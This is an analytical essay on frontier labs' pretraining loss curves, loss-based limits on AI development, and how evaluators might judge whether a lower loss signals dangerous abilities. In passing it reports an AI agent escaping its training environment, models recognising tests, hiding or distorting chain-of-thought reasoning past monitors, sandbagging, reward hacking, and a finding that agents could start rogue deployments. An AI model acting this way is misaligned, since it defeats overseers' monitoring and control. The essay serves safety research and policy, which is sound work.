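If the bend is real, it has two main explanations. One is that AI has started to speed up AI research. 杨 reports Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's models have begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, as well as helping with alignment and monitoring. Such a feedback loop could keep the loss falling quickly, or make it fall even faster.

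The other is gw's suggestion that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining. gw points out that five or six months separate Spud, the model from around March 2026, from GPT-6.2, and that outsiders usually estimate the largest training runs take three or four months. That left OpenAI time to use its accumulated computing power for a few successively larger runs, which may have overlapped.

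Anthropic's loss curve is a partial test of whether AI assistance is the main reason OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. If it is, we would expect Anthropic's loss to fall faster too, since its researchers also have strong models to help them. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss did fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the difference comes from how flat OpenAI's loss had been before.

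The values that 机器之心 lists suggest that Anthropic's loss curve bends mildly at most. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by an average of about 0.020 a year, in its own units. Between two released models, Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 in the autumn, it fell at a rate of 0.02 to 0.03 a year. The rate reaches 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier one, only if we end with the unreleased model from November instead, and that model is dated before any release, which makes the decline look faster. The lack of a sharp bend favours gw's explanation, because a catch-up would be specific to OpenAI, but AI assistance could also have helped OpenAI more than Anthropic.

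There is a similar dispute about Anthropic's capability scores. In a recent comment on the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Many people credit reasoning models for the first speed-up and coding agents for the second. nostalgebraist asks why the second couldn't be the same gain from reasoning models, reaching Anthropic later. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and the frontier as a whole is not moving at four times its original pace.

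### The bend that capability did not follow

Capability did not accelerate when OpenAI's loss did. METR found no break at that time in ECI or in its own index, MCI, which it describes in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The break in capability had come two years earlier, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived, after which the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as before.

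Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, each 0.01 nat reduction in loss brought 3.6 points of AECI. At that rate, a loss that falls by 0.156 nats a year would have added 56 points a year. OpenAI's AECI rose by only about 17 points a year between o3 and Astra. If it kept rising at that pace after February 2026, as the lack of a break in the trend suggests, then each 0.01 nat reduction brought at most 1.1 points on average, even if post-training contributed nothing.

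On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note, which Techkoll summarises. They think a model's benchmark results depend on the strength of the base model, which loss partly measures, and on how well the finished model uses additional output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer. ECI and MCI let a model use its output tokens flexibly, so they reflect both factors. The balance between the two has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

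As an example with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI gained 4 points on the capability index from better base models in 2025 and 13 from better use of output tokens. If it then gained 12 from base models and 5 from output tokens in 2026, the index would rise by 17 points in both years and have no bend, even though the loss did.

The explanation fits the history of OpenAI's models, but it holds only if progress on output tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That could have happened, since a company that moves researchers and computing power to pretraining has less of both for other work. The researchers offer the explanation only as a possibility, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

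A delay before lower loss improves benchmark scores would explain the mismatch equally well. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could already reason step by step, but OpenAI took until late 2024 to turn that ability into o1. If post-training takes a year or more to exploit a better base model, much of the benefit of the 2026 losses hasn't reached the benchmarks yet. That would be the most worrying possibility for safety, because capability could keep rising quickly after the loss stops falling.

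The indices might also miss some progress. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When models approach the top score on most available tests, an index can barely distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. OpenAI's models began to produce original mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which may be a bigger advance than a steady 17 points a year suggests.

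### What 0.01 nats has bought

These figures give several exchange rates between loss and capability for OpenAI's models.

| From → to | Fall in loss | Change in AECI | Points per 0.01 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | +10 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.5 → GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.115 | +39.4 | 3.4 |
| o3 → GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.141 | +27.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 0.002 | +22 | 110 |
| o3 → GPT-4.5 | 0.026 | −12 | −4.6 |

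The last two rows compare a model that reasons at length with one that doesn't, so their rates don't measure the effect of pretraining. The same is true of the second row, although its rate looks sensible.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the fairest pair to compare from the earlier period, because neither reasons at length. They differ in loss by almost exactly as much as Astra and the unreleased model do. At the rate between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a difference of 0.029 nats would correspond to about 10 points. This estimate may be too high, since OpenAI had nine months to improve its post-training between the two releases.

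For the later period, the best pair is o3 and Astra, both reasoning models. At their rate, OpenAI's gap of 0.029 nats would be worth about 6 points, but 19 months of better post-training account for some of the rise. Ivanov estimated that open reasoning models gain 6.9 ECI points a year at a fixed loss. If OpenAI's models improved at the same rate and the two scales were similar, post-training would explain 11 of the 27 points. That leaves 1.2 points for every 0.01 nats, or between 3 and 4 points for OpenAI's gap. The rate has therefore either stayed the same since GPT-4.5 or fallen by up to two-thirds. These estimates show no sign yet of the larger returns that Pachocki expects near the floor, though an index with an arbitrary scale might not reveal them.

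Anthropic's rate also varies. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, its models gained 10.1 points for every 0.01 drop in loss. A straight line fitted to the seven models from 2026 gives 5.6 points, and individual models fall about 2 points above or below that line. Neither rate applies to OpenAI's 0.029, because 0.01 is a much larger share of the total loss on Anthropic's scale.

If the past is any guide, OpenAI's unreleased model should score between 3 and 10 ECI points above Astra after similar post-training. On a benchmark where Astra scores 50%, that would mean a score between 57% and 73%, given the steepness assumed earlier. A gain of only 3 points would be hard to detect. For Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, Epoch AI gives an ECI of 154.0 with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is 6.9 points wide. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model,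 so outsiders can't yet check the estimate.

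## Can a loss value serve as a limit on AI development?

Outsiders know the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model but can only estimate how much more it can do than GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki nevertheless wants AI companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan also wants shared ways to slow development but thinks a limit on pretraining loss would restrain the wrong part of training.

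### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki expects transformative new abilities once models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code. He also expects safety checks to become less reliable, partly because models will recognise tests more often. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes a paragraph in which Pachocki asks companies to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the arguments for their safety. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would promise not to cross the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow.

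His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and a monitor, usually another model, checks that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

Pachocki doesn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). If he wants it near 0.70, there is little time to agree on it, because at this year's pace OpenAI will reach that value about 11 weeks after its unreleased model.

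Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November. Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is an awkward measure for a limit set relative to people, since GPT-2 already predicted text better than people do.

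Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki had suggested that independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety requirements. He also said the best argument he knew against slowing down was that the world needs much smarter models soon to defend itself against other AI.

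In September, an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in response. The company argues that cautious developers will fall behind unless everyone follows the same rules.

### Why loss is attractive as a limit

A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, but loss can keep falling until it reaches the entropy of the text. Loss also reflects many abilities at once, so it may fall as a model progresses towards an ability that nobody has thought to test. A company can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which 机器之心 lists among Pachocki's reasons for choosing it.

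Loss also means the same thing whether people or AI systems do the research. This matters because both companies fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss, so any limit would be somewhat arbitrary. It could still be useful, because companies mainly need an agreed point at which to stop and check.

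Loss is also linked more directly to monitoring. OpenAI tries to reward only the results of a model's reasoning. Pachocki thinks the model then has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought, so monitors can watch whatever ability comes from written reasoning. They can't watch what the model works out without writing it down.

Suppose a plan to sabotage some software takes 20 steps of reasoning. A model that can do only three steps without writing anything down has to record intermediate results, which a monitor can read, while one that can do all 20 doesn't have to write any of its reasoning. Pachocki says that better pretraining is making models much smarter even without written reasoning. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's models can do more tasks this way as their loss falls, so a limit on loss would restrain the abilities that are hardest to monitor.

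Pachocki gives two other reasons why OpenAI can rely less on chains of thought, and a loss limit might not help with either. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

Kaplan concedes the problem is real. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought became somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its chain of thought on request better than earlier models could. He replies that better pretraining will improve the monitors too. But even a much better monitor can't read reasoning that a model never wrote, so it would have to judge the model by its actions or, as Pachocki hopes will become possible, by its internal activity.

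### Gains that a loss limit would miss

Reinforcement learning doesn't change a base model's loss, so a loss limit would not restrict how much of it companies do. Kaplan points out that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 is more capable. For example, a minimum loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 (0.876) and allowed o3 (0.902).

Ivanov found that open models kept improving at a fixed loss, about half as fast as the best open models overall. If the same applies to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most slow progress to 52% of its speed without the limit (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A year's worth of gains would then take about 23 months.

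Ivanov thinks that halving could be better than nothing, and might even be the right amount, but is unsure whether the estimate would hold under a real limit. The estimate covers a period when developers were free to improve their pretraining. Under a limit, they would move researchers and computing power to post-training, which might then progress faster. But if Pachocki is right that post-training mostly draws out what the base model has already learned, these gains would eventually run out. Nobody has tried a limit, so there is no direct evidence about which effect would be larger.

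### Reporting a loss that is too high

Companies usually want their models to look as strong as possible, but a limit would give them a reason to make their base models look weak. Kaplan sees this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. If two training methods led to equally good products, a company could choose the one with the worse pretraining loss without deliberately cheating.

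Making a base model's loss look worse would do a company almost no harm, because neither its customers nor its staff care about that number. Making a finished model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores. Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch that lie.

The distortion could also be very small. OpenAI's unreleased model typically gives the correct token a probability only about 3% higher than Astra does, so making its predictions that much worse would hide the entire 0.029-nat gap. Researchers who weren't trying to evade a limit have already found training choices that change a model's performance on tasks while barely changing its loss.

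Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, agrees with Kaplan that it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate, but accepts that a company could easily raise its model's loss on a particular dataset on purpose.

This kind of manipulation can make a model's loss look higher than it is, but not lower, so a score above the limit doesn't prove that the company has stayed within it. If a model scores below the limit on text it has never seen, it really does predict that well.

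### The pressure towards more reinforcement learning

Kaplan also objects that a loss limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that couldn't improve their base models would take smaller, cheaper ones and train them much harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can amplify the bad behaviour, including a tendency to pursue high scores for their own sake. According to Kaplan, some recently reported incidents came from faulty environments.

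He also thinks that stronger base models learn more general lessons from alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. As evidence, he cites an automated audit of four Claude models post-trained at the same time. The audit scores misaligned behaviour, so a lower score is better.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
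| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. With only four models, chance alone would put the scores in this order one time in 24.

The audit also doesn't test the main claim, because the models differ in the strength of their base but, as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, not in how much reinforcement learning they had. A better test would audit two equally capable models, one built with light reinforcement learning on a strong base and the other with heavy reinforcement learning on a weak base. Anthropic could do this with small models.

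Pachocki seems to share Kaplan's worry that heavy reinforcement learning can undo alignment. In his September essay, he wrote that a model whose thinking seems aligned can learn to distort its reasoning after enough training on very hard goals. They disagree about whether a limit on loss would lead to more reinforcement learning of this kind, and whether that would be worse than base models that can do a lot without visible reasoning. Kaplan thinks limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk.

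### Other ways to slow development

In a post that thezvi quotes, Cotra, at METR, welcomed OpenAI's figures and called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone.

thezvi thinks loss is highly useful to track, but objects that it misses at least half the picture and is hard to compare across companies. The blogger wants every leading company to publish its losses anyway, since the changes from one of a company's models to the next are informative on their own. Anthropic published its figures four days after thezvi called on it to do so, and some readers then urged Google to follow.

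Stein-Perlman opposes any limit on how capable a model may be. Companies could obey such a limit and keep improving their algorithms. If China then stole the research, Stein-Perlman thinks the slowdown would probably end suddenly, with all those improvements available at once. Nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute or, as a second choice, make companies wait before they deploy new models. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until companies have agreed on rules.

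Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures. These include capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses some of the same topics, with figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

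Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days after a company trains a new internal model, during which the company would test the model but not use it to improve AI capabilities. Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements" as well as loss, so the two companies may be closer than their arguments suggest, though OpenAI would make loss the main measure and Anthropic would treat it as one signal among several.

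### Thresholds on training compute

Governments already use training compute to decide which models need special rules. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10^25. A company that crosses these thresholds can still train its model, but it takes on duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

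In some ways, compute is easier to regulate than loss. A company can estimate compute before training starts, and an operation is the same unit at every company, so regulators don't need a secret test text or a correction for tokenizers.

However, better training methods let companies build stronger models without using more compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 threshold, often far below it, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single training run, even if nothing restricted its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A cap on a company's total compute would therefore restrain it more than a cap on each training run.

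Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. This tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of progress if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate. It would offset about 27 months if the compute needed halves every eight months, as the older estimate from losses implies.

A loss limit would become outdated more slowly than a compute limit, because it accounts for better pretraining methods. Only improvements outside pretraining would weaken it.

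| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a company knows the result | Roughly, before training | By the end of pretraining | After post-training |
| Reflects better pretraining methods | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reflects reinforcement learning | Only the compute it uses, if the rule counts it | No | Yes |
| What it takes to look further from the limit | False records | A training method with a worse loss | A weaker product or false scores |

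### Requirements for a shared loss test

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so a common limit would require measuring every company's models on the same text. Keeping that text secret would keep it out of training data and make it harder for companies to make a model worse only on that text. A varied text would be harder to target than code alone, and Ivanov's work suggests the results would be similar.

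Testers would also need to replace the text from time to time, since every test risks exposing it. No two texts have the same entropy, so the limit would have to change with the text. Testers could work out the new limit by measuring some older models on both texts. Suppose the limit is 0.27 bits per byte, and an older model scores 0.30 on the old text and 0.33 on the new one. If testers add the difference, the new limit is 0.300. If they scale the limit in proportion, it is 0.297. That difference of 0.003 matters, because at four bytes per token, OpenAI's gap of 0.029 nats is only about 0.010 bits per byte. Results from several older models would show which method fits better.

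Stating the limit in bits per byte would remove the effect of tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose, with invented figures, that both companies' models predict a text equally well, at 0.27 bits per byte, but OpenAI's tokens average four bytes and Anthropic's three. OpenAI's loss would be 0.75 nats per token and Anthropic's 0.56, so a rule against going below 0.70 nats per token would stop Anthropic but not OpenAI.

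Three OpenAI employees replied that correcting for this was not hard, and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim complains that a company acting in good faith wouldn't leave its rivals to explain why a shared rule needs adjusting.

The rule would also have to specify how much preceding text a model may see and which version of the model counts. Kaplan warns that companies could move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. A test run before that stage would miss the improvement.

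Someone independent would have to measure the loss. An outside tester would have to send the company the secret text or obtain a copy of the model, but the tester wouldn't want to reveal the text and the company wouldn't want to hand over the model. Independent evaluators working inside the company could avoid this by running the test there and publishing only the score. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having such evaluators. Anthropic plans to bring them in from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. With that access, they could also check that the base model they test is the one behind the company's products, and that the company has no stronger, unreported model.

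## How should an evaluator judge whether a lower loss signals a dangerous jump?

An evaluator who has confirmed a loss of 0.732, down from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, still has to decide whether the drop warrants no action, another round of tests, or a halt in training. Three companies once had numerical rules based on effective compute for part of this decision, but all three have dropped them.

### Compute triggers and what replaced them

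Under the first versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a company repeated its tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple. Whether OpenAI's gap of 0.029 nats would have triggered new tests depends on the entropy of the test code, which is unknown. The last column uses the same scaling exponent as before, 0.178.

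| Company | Growth in effective compute | Other trigger | The gap sets it off if the floor is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 0.51 |
| Anthropic (2023) | 4 times | Every three months | 0.63 |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6 times | Three months of fine-tuning progress | 0.655 |

Anthropic required new tests when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one tested. To leave a safety buffer, the tests were supposed to rule out danger even in a model with six times the effective compute of the one tested.

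In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its techniques couldn't give confident ones that far ahead. Some of its tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as best-of-n sampling. Compute triggers were also weak because post-training can add a lot of ability for little extra compute.

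Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, instead lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a team develop new biological weapons. Anthropic assesses its models against the list in regular Risk Reports, and published one in February 2026 and another in August. It says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

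One of these thresholds concerns the pace of progress. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

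Whether progress has sped up depends on the measure. OpenAI's loss has been falling at seven times its earlier rate, but its capability scores showed no acceleration at that point. Anthropic's rule refers to capabilities overall, so a faster fall in loss wouldn't be enough to meet it.

The same rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to do so if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it fears that if one company paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

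Google DeepMind's 2025 version replaced the sixfold rule with regular tests, and extra tests for models that show an exceptional increase in capability. The same year, OpenAI replaced its twofold rule with tests of each new frontier model. OpenAI began rewriting its framework again in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

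No fixed rule now specifies how an evaluator should respond to a 0.029 fall in loss, but the evaluator can still use the loss as one input to a longer procedure.

### Confirming the gap

The evaluator should begin with the easy checks. They should confirm that both models were tested on the same text with the same tokenizer, compute an error bar that treats each file as one observation, and measure how much the loss varies across each model's last few saved versions. Repeating the measurement on several kinds of text is also worthwhile.

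The new model could still be dangerous even if the gap turns out to be noise. For example, o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. A confirmed gap is a reason to look harder, but an evaluator should complete the later steps either way.

### Loss on text from the dangerous field

The next step is to measure loss on text about the subjects that matter, such as virology or software exploits, because improvement on that text would barely change the average loss.

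A model's dangerous knowledge can also change without a change in its general ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of such threats, with no observed decline in unrelated abilities. Average loss would be a poor way to tell these models from ones trained on unfiltered data.

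Checking many fields creates false alarms. If noise has a 5% chance of producing an apparent gain in each field, an evaluator who checks 20 fields has a 64% chance of seeing at least one false gain. Testing the model on a second sample of text from the suspicious field would expose most of these errors. Even a real gain shows only that the model predicts writing about the field better. For example, a model may predict virology terms accurately and still be unable to guide anyone through an experiment.

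### Forecasting scores before the tests

An evaluator who writes down a predicted range before testing can tell a surprise from ordinary progress. The prediction needs to account for post-training as well as loss. Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 open models from the base model's loss and the release date. The fit explained 90% of the variance, so the typical error was about a third of the spread in scores between models. A forecast for a new model would probably be less accurate, because Ivanov's fit was to existing models.

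Forecasting what agents can do is harder. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on the past results of 38 models. It then used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons, and that rating to predict its scores on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it predicted that the best agents would reach 87% by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5. An error of six points would be good enough for most planning, but it is little evidence that the method could predict an ability no model has shown yet.

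Two methods try to predict abilities that smaller models barely have. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), Hu, Liu and colleagues sampled answers from small models until one was correct, which let them measure success rates too low for an ordinary test. They used these rates to predict the code-writing score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters to within 0.05%. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability without fine-tuning. OpenAI's gap is worth about 1.9 times the compute if the floor is 0.50, which is within that range, but 5.5 times if the floor is 0.65. Neither study used dangerous tasks or models of Astra's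 size.

A related problem is to forecast how often a model will misbehave once millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tackled this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each of a limited number of queries, they estimated the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, n, and found that it roughly follows

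−ln(highest probability) = C/n^k

where C and k are constants fitted to the worst queries in the sample. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a billion chance of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10 million chance (invented figures). The formula then gives about one in 280,000 for the worst of 10,000 queries, and one in 2,000 for the worst of a million.

Jones and colleagues forecast a model's risk over up to 1,000 times more queries than they had sampled. In their tests on misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For harmful actions by agents, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. These forecasts extend from a small sample of a model's behaviour to a larger sample of the same model's behaviour, so they can't predict how its successor will behave. They also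 work only if the sampled queries resemble those that real users will send.

### Testing the finished model

The evaluator then tests the model after post-training, with good tools and several attempts at each task, because weak elicitation can hide much of what a model can do. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, but expected only 54% by the same date from agents with simple, general-purpose software around them. That 33-point gap is larger than any plausible effect of a 0.029-nat difference in loss.

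A model might also deliberately underperform, particularly if it recognises the test. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. A model that hides an ability strategically might be harder to unlock, but fine-tuning is a much stronger check than prompting alone.

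The number of attempts limits how much an evaluator can conclude when a model fails every one. If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, its true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 failures, the rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate 1,000 attempts would produce an average of 10 successes.

### Comparing the result with the forecast

On a benchmark where Astra scores 50%, the earlier estimates put the unreleased model between 57% and 73% after similar post-training. With 100 tasks, a score in that range has a standard error of nearly five points from chance alone. A score of 75% would therefore be unremarkable, while 90% would mean a change that the loss didn't predict. If the model scores 45%, the evaluator should suspect poor elicitation before concluding that the model is weaker.

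On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI ran more tests, and two weeks later its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did, making it the first OpenAI model to get that designation. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because OpenAI has already crossed that threshold for hacking, we can't use the unreleased model's loss to predict whether it will.

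The comparison becomes less useful as models approach the limit of what tests can measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit for METR's tests.

### When the threshold is unknown

Suppose Astra lacks some dangerous ability, and the ability is equally likely to appear at any loss from 0.761 down to 0.68, the bottom of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. The unreleased model has covered 0.029 of those 0.081 nats, so the chance that it has the ability is 0.029/0.081, or 36%. Other assumptions give very different answers.

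| Where the ability might appear | Chance that a model at 0.732 has it |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0.761 to 0.70 | 48% |
| Anywhere from 0.761 to 0.68 | 36% |
| The same range, with equal chances for each doubling of effective compute (floor 0.65) | 23% |
| The same range, but with a 50% chance that it doesn't appear there at all | 18% |
| Anywhere from 0.761 to 0.50 | 11% |
| 80% between 0.70 and 0.68, 20% spread evenly from 0.761 to 0.68 | 7% |

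The published evidence doesn't show which row is right. The last row gives fairly heavy weight to Pachocki's forecast, and it has the lowest chance because the unreleased model hasn't reached his range.

These figures are for a single ability. If there are five dangerous abilities, each with an independent threshold somewhere between 0.761 and 0.68, the chance of having crossed at least one is 89%. Abilities probably tend to appear together, which would bring the chance closer to the 36% for a single ability.

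The risk also grows with each step. If OpenAI could establish that the model at 0.732 lacks the ability, the threshold would have to lie in the remaining 0.052 nats, and another fall of 0.029 would have a 56% chance of crossing it. So a run of safe models is no evidence that the next step of the same size will be safe, unless it also makes us doubt that the threshold is in the range.

Test results change these odds, and better tests change them more. If the chance starts at 36% and the tests raise a false alarm 5% of the time, tests that catch the ability 80% of the time when it is there would lower the chance to about 11% with a clean result and raise it to 90% with an alarm. With weaker elicitation that catches the ability only 40% of the time, a clean result still leaves a 26% chance. The calculation assumes a sharp threshold, but real abilities may arrive gradually or depend partly on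 luck in training.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

An evaluator doesn't need a precise probability to choose a response. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a precaution is worth taking when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

At a probability of 36%, testing is justified if a miss is at least 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. At 7%, a miss has to be at least 13 times as bad. If a false alarm means a few weeks of unnecessary testing and a miss means releasing a model that helps someone build a weapon, even 1% is enough, so testing is justified in every row of the table.

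More burdensome precautions need more evidence. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concern about AI improving itself. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, loss falls by about 0.018 nats in six weeks. A company could reasonably run more tests because of a fall in loss alone, but it would want test results before it stopped training for long.

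A loss trigger could also go off too often to be informative. If OpenAI ran a full set of tests after every 0.029 fall in loss, it would run them about five times a year at the 2026 pace. At the earlier pace, it would have run them less than once a year and missed o3. So any loss trigger has to be backed up by scheduled tests, as the compute triggers were.

### Which conversions would change a decision

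The ways of restating OpenAI's gap give these results.

| Conversion | Result for 0.029 nats | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 4 trillion to one over 1,000 tokens | The length of the passage |
| Compute | 1.2 to 37 times | The entropy of the test code |
| Time | 10 weeks or 16 months | Which period counts as normal |
| Attempts | 18 for a 100-token answer, 2 million for 500 tokens | That Astra must imitate every detail of the newer model's answers |
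| Text an ideal judge needs to tell the model from people | 5 tokens for both models, or 38 for Astra and 72 for the newer one | The entropy of the test code |
| Capability index | 3 to 10 points | How much of past gains came from post-training |

The likelihood ratio shouldn't change any decision, because even a trivial gap in loss produces an enormous ratio over a long enough passage. The attempts in the table shouldn't either, but a measured number of attempts would matter a great deal. If Astra needs five tries at a dangerous task to match one by the newer model, anyone with access to Astra can already do nearly as much harm. If it needs 50,000, the newer model makes the task practical for many more people.

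The time estimate helps evaluators schedule assessments. If a step of this size takes 10 weeks, they have about that long to finish one assessment before the next model is due for one. The compute figure shows how far a forecast must extrapolate, but its range is too wide to justify action by itself. The capability estimate is the most useful row for judging danger, because an evaluator can turn it into predicted scores and check them. The judge's reading time shouldn't affect a decision, since a model can be dangerous without sounding human.

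### What outsiders can check

Almost every step in this procedure needs something only the company has: the test code, the base model, the saved versions or the unreleased product. Anthropic itself argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that finding out takes evidence from inside companies.

METR has had the most access so far. Between March and June 2026, it studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026).

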